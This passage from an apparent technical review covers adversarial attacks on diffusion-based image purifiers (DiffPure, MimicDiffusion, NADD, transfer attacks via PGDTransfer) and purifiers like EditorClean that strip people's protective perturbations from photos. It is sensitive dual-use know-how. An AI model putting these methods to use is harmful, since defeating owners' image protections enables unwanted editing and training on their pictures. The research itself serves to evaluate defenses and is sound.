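The table compares results, in percent, on 256 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. "Worst of ten" is DiffHammer's score. For "majority of ten", the defense purifies each image ten times and returns the most common label.

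| Purifier | Attack | Worst of ten, earlier gradients | Worst of ten, DiffGrad | Majority of ten, DiffGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Standard | 36.91 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 33.79 | 15.63 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure | DiffHammer | 22.66 | 10.16 | 38.28 |
| GDMP | Standard | 31.05 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| GDMP | DiffAttack | 37.70 | 3.91 | 14.45 |
| GDMP | DiffHammer | 27.54 | 7.81 | 25.39 |

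The correction may not explain the whole drop in the "standard" rows, because the earlier attack was PGD and the later one was AutoAttack. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the specialized attacks have no advantage once the gradients are correct. The majority scores mostly support this, but under the worst-of-ten score, DiffHammer beat the standard attack on DiffPure by 7 points, or 18 images, a difference that may not be due to chance.

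Much of DiffPure's decline comes from how it was scored. When Kassis and colleagues purified each adversarial image only once, accuracy under their attack was 48.05%, close to what Lee and Kim had measured. However, their attack used ten steps rather than Lee and Kim's 200.

The worst-of-ten score partly measures luck, because an attack of 100 steps gets up to 1,000 chances to succeed. BPDA, for example, reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 32.81% by that score but to 72.27% under majority voting, so many of its successes probably came from rare failures of the purifier.

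### What majority voting adds

Kassis and colleagues propose majority voting as a partial remedy. If each run fails 10% of the time, the chance that at least six of ten runs fail is about one in 7,000. If each run fails 60% of the time, the chance is 63% and rises with more runs. Voting therefore protects against perturbations that work occasionally, but not against those that work on most runs. Randomized smoothing uses the same vote, but here there are too few copies to give a useful guarantee.

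With DiffPure in front of a standard classifier on ImageNet at 4/255, voting among eight copies raised robust accuracy from 12.11% to 29.69%. Clean accuracy with the vote was 77.02%.

A second attack by Kassis and colleagues removed nearly all of this protection. They reasoned that random noise easily masks changes that differ sharply from one pixel to the next, so they built smoother perturbations that spread across neighboring pixels. The attack passes the image through a chain of filters whose settings vary from pixel to pixel and adjusts those settings to mislead the classifier. Under majority voting, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10 and to 0% on ImageNet.

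These figures aren't comparable with those at 4/255 or 8/255, because the attack limits LPIPS instead of the change to each pixel. LPIPS measures the visible difference between two pictures by comparing the features a neural network extracts from them. Kassis and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, a threshold from earlier work on imperceptible changes.

They also present a theorem that they believe shows an attack through the purifier takes control of the diffusion model. But the proof treats the model's weights as if they changed with the input, when in practice the weights are fixed and the attacker changes only the images that pass through them. Still, a denoiser is a neural network that makes errors, so it may not return a natural image when the input was designed to prevent that.

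MimicDiffusion is a clearer case of gradient masking. It generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only for guidance, so the whole gradient has to pass through the guidance. Computing that gradient requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing gradients and measured 25.78% when the label was decided by a vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.73% when a single misclassified copy counted as a successful attack.

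### NADD and higher noise

*NADD*, published in January 2026, describes a purifier that adds much more noise than DiffPure and then steers the reconstruction back toward the input. Its target is the input plus a random displacement:

x̄ = xₐ + r · v/‖v‖

Here v is a random direction and r is a random length between 0.75 and 1. The target therefore lies in a thin shell around the input, which the paper calls a ring. Each denoising step combines the diffusion model's own update with a pull toward this target. Once the remaining noise falls below a chosen level, the pull stops and later steps use only the diffusion model's update.

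The pull has to stop before the end because xₐ may be adversarial. When it continued to the end, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to zero because the method rebuilt the perturbation. The random displacement does little to prevent this, since it usually points in an unrelated direction and is shorter than the perturbation. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a length of about 1.7. Most of the cleaning must therefore happen after the pull stops. Stopping it earlier improved robustness to maximum-change attacks but lowered clean accuracy.

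On 512 ImageNet pictures at 4/255, *NADD* reports 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 38.71% for DiffPure. Clean accuracy was 76.23%. The method takes 1.08 seconds per picture, while Lee and Kim's eight runs take 47 seconds.

The researchers strengthened their attacks by computing full gradients, which was feasible because NADD needs fewer than 38 steps, and by averaging them over 20 random runs. But the ImageNet results include only AutoAttack, which Lee and Kim had found too weak for random purifiers. On CIFAR-10, NADD's accuracy was 71.09% under AutoAttack but 59.52% under PGD with EOT, so the ImageNet figure is probably too high as well. The paper doesn't report repeated-submission scores and leaves attacks aimed specifically at its noise and correction steps to future work.

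*NADD* describes 44.23% as a record for both purification and adversarial training, but the adversarially trained classifiers in its comparison are all older ones. The robust ImageNet classifiers that Räber and colleagues tested all scored well above 44% under PGD at the same budget. Adversarial training also did better under PGD in *NADD*'s own comparison on CIFAR-10, where the best classifier of the same design scored 66.01%.

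### One attack against eight purifiers

All these tests attack a particular purifier. Wang and colleagues (July 2026) asked whether an attacker could instead prepare adversarial images on a different one. Their attack, PGDTransfer, uses a light diffusion surrogate that adds noise at the usual 150-step level and removes it in only three steps. It runs 40 steps of PGD through this surrogate and a ResNet-50, averaging the gradients over five random runs. The attacker knows the classifier but cannot inspect or query the target purifier.

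The researchers used 500 ImageNet-style pictures and a budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of pictures with a wrong label, in percent.

| Purifier | No attack | PGD on the classifier alone | PGDTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 100.0 | 87.6 |
| Mean filter | 13.0 | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Noise and Gaussian filter | 11.0 | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 10.6 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 4.8 | 6.0 | 63.6 |
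| MimicDiffusion | 7.6 | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 4.6 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 4.4 | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 2.2 | 6.2 | 91.2 |

Wang and colleagues report average success rates of 25.7% for ordinary PGD and 80.4% for PGDTransfer. Both averages include the undefended classifier in the first row. The averages over the eight purifiers alone are about 16.5% and 79.5%.

The success rates also include mistakes that the purifiers cause without any attack. According to the paper, every system classified the test pictures correctly beforehand, but its table shows error rates of up to 13% on clean pictures. After subtracting these mistakes, ordinary PGD raised DiffPure's error rate by only 1.2 percentage points. The subtraction makes little difference to the result for PGDTransfer, which raised the error rate by 58.8 points.

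Some of the transfer is expected because DiffPure and several other diffusion purifiers use the same 150-step noise level as the surrogate. Transfer to JPEG is more surprising, since JPEG compression adds no noise and uses no neural network. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. When the researchers used a mean filter as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on only 7.4% of pictures against DiffPure and 35.8% against JPEG. They explain that a weak purifier lets through many perturbations that a stronger one would remove, so an attacker should practice on a strong purifier.

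The choice of surrogate and averaging mattered more than specialized losses. With the same surrogate, DiffAttack averaged a 76.8% success rate and DiffHammer 64.5%. Kassis and colleagues' smooth attack averaged 58.1% when limited to the same LPIPS distance as PGDTransfer. BPDA with the identity function succeeded on only 15.8% of images against DiffPure.

PGDTransfer took 2.3 minutes per picture. Averaging over ten random runs instead of five raised its success rate against DiffPure to 67.4% but increased the time to 21.4 minutes. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the original version succeeded on 97.8% of pictures defended with DiffPure and 99.6% of those defended with JPEG.

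These results weaken the case for keeping the choice of purifier secret or switching between purifiers at random. However, all the tests used the same ResNet-50, which the attacker could differentiate through, so they don't show how well the attack would work if both the purifier and the classifier were unknown.

### When the purifier moves last

The same techniques can remove the protective perturbations that people add to their own pictures, as in the super-resolution tests on portraits. Many of these perturbations are meant to make image-editing models produce poor results.

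In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (March 2026), Zhao, Zhai and colleagues tested six such protections on 2,100 editing tasks. Each protection targeted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and could change pixel values by up to 16/255. Their main purifier, EditorClean, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then prompts a different image model, FLUX.1, to redraw the scene without the noise. They adapted FLUX.1 using about 2,000 ordinary pictures with artificial noise and no protected pictures.

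They measured the result by editing each protected picture and its clean original in the same way and comparing the two edits. The table gives the average peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. Higher is better, and a rise of 6 decibels halves the typical pixel difference.

| Protection | No purifier | JPEG | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.70 | 16.27 | 18.53 |
| AdvPaint | 13.83 | 16.94 | 19.35 |
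| DiffusionGuard | 15.24 | 18.35 | 19.32 |
| MIST | 14.57 | 16.32 | 17.87 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.66 | 16.39 | 17.52 |
| SDS | 16.03 | 16.98 | 19.14 |
| None | – | 22.23 | 19.58 |

EditorClean scored 19.58 dB on unprotected pictures, which is roughly the best it could achieve. It came within half a decibel of this for AdvPaint, DiffusionGuard and SDS. PhotoGuard and MIST resisted it better, but adding stronger noise before the redrawing raised the scores for both to about 18.3 dB. With a budget of 8/255, JPEG compression scored higher than EditorClean against DiffusionGuard, at 20.31 dB compared with 19.43 dB.

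Purification also made protected pictures usable for training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to reproduce particular subjects. When the training pictures were protected with PhotoGuard, 23.7% of the generated images showed the right kind of subject. Purifying the pictures before training raised this to 61.3%, about the same as for unprotected pictures.

None of the protections was designed to withstand EditorClean. Such a non-adaptive test would be weak evidence for a classifier defense, but it is realistic here because the owner has to choose a perturbation before publishing the picture. Even if the owner designed it to survive EditorClean, anyone with a copy could try another purifier, including one developed after publication.
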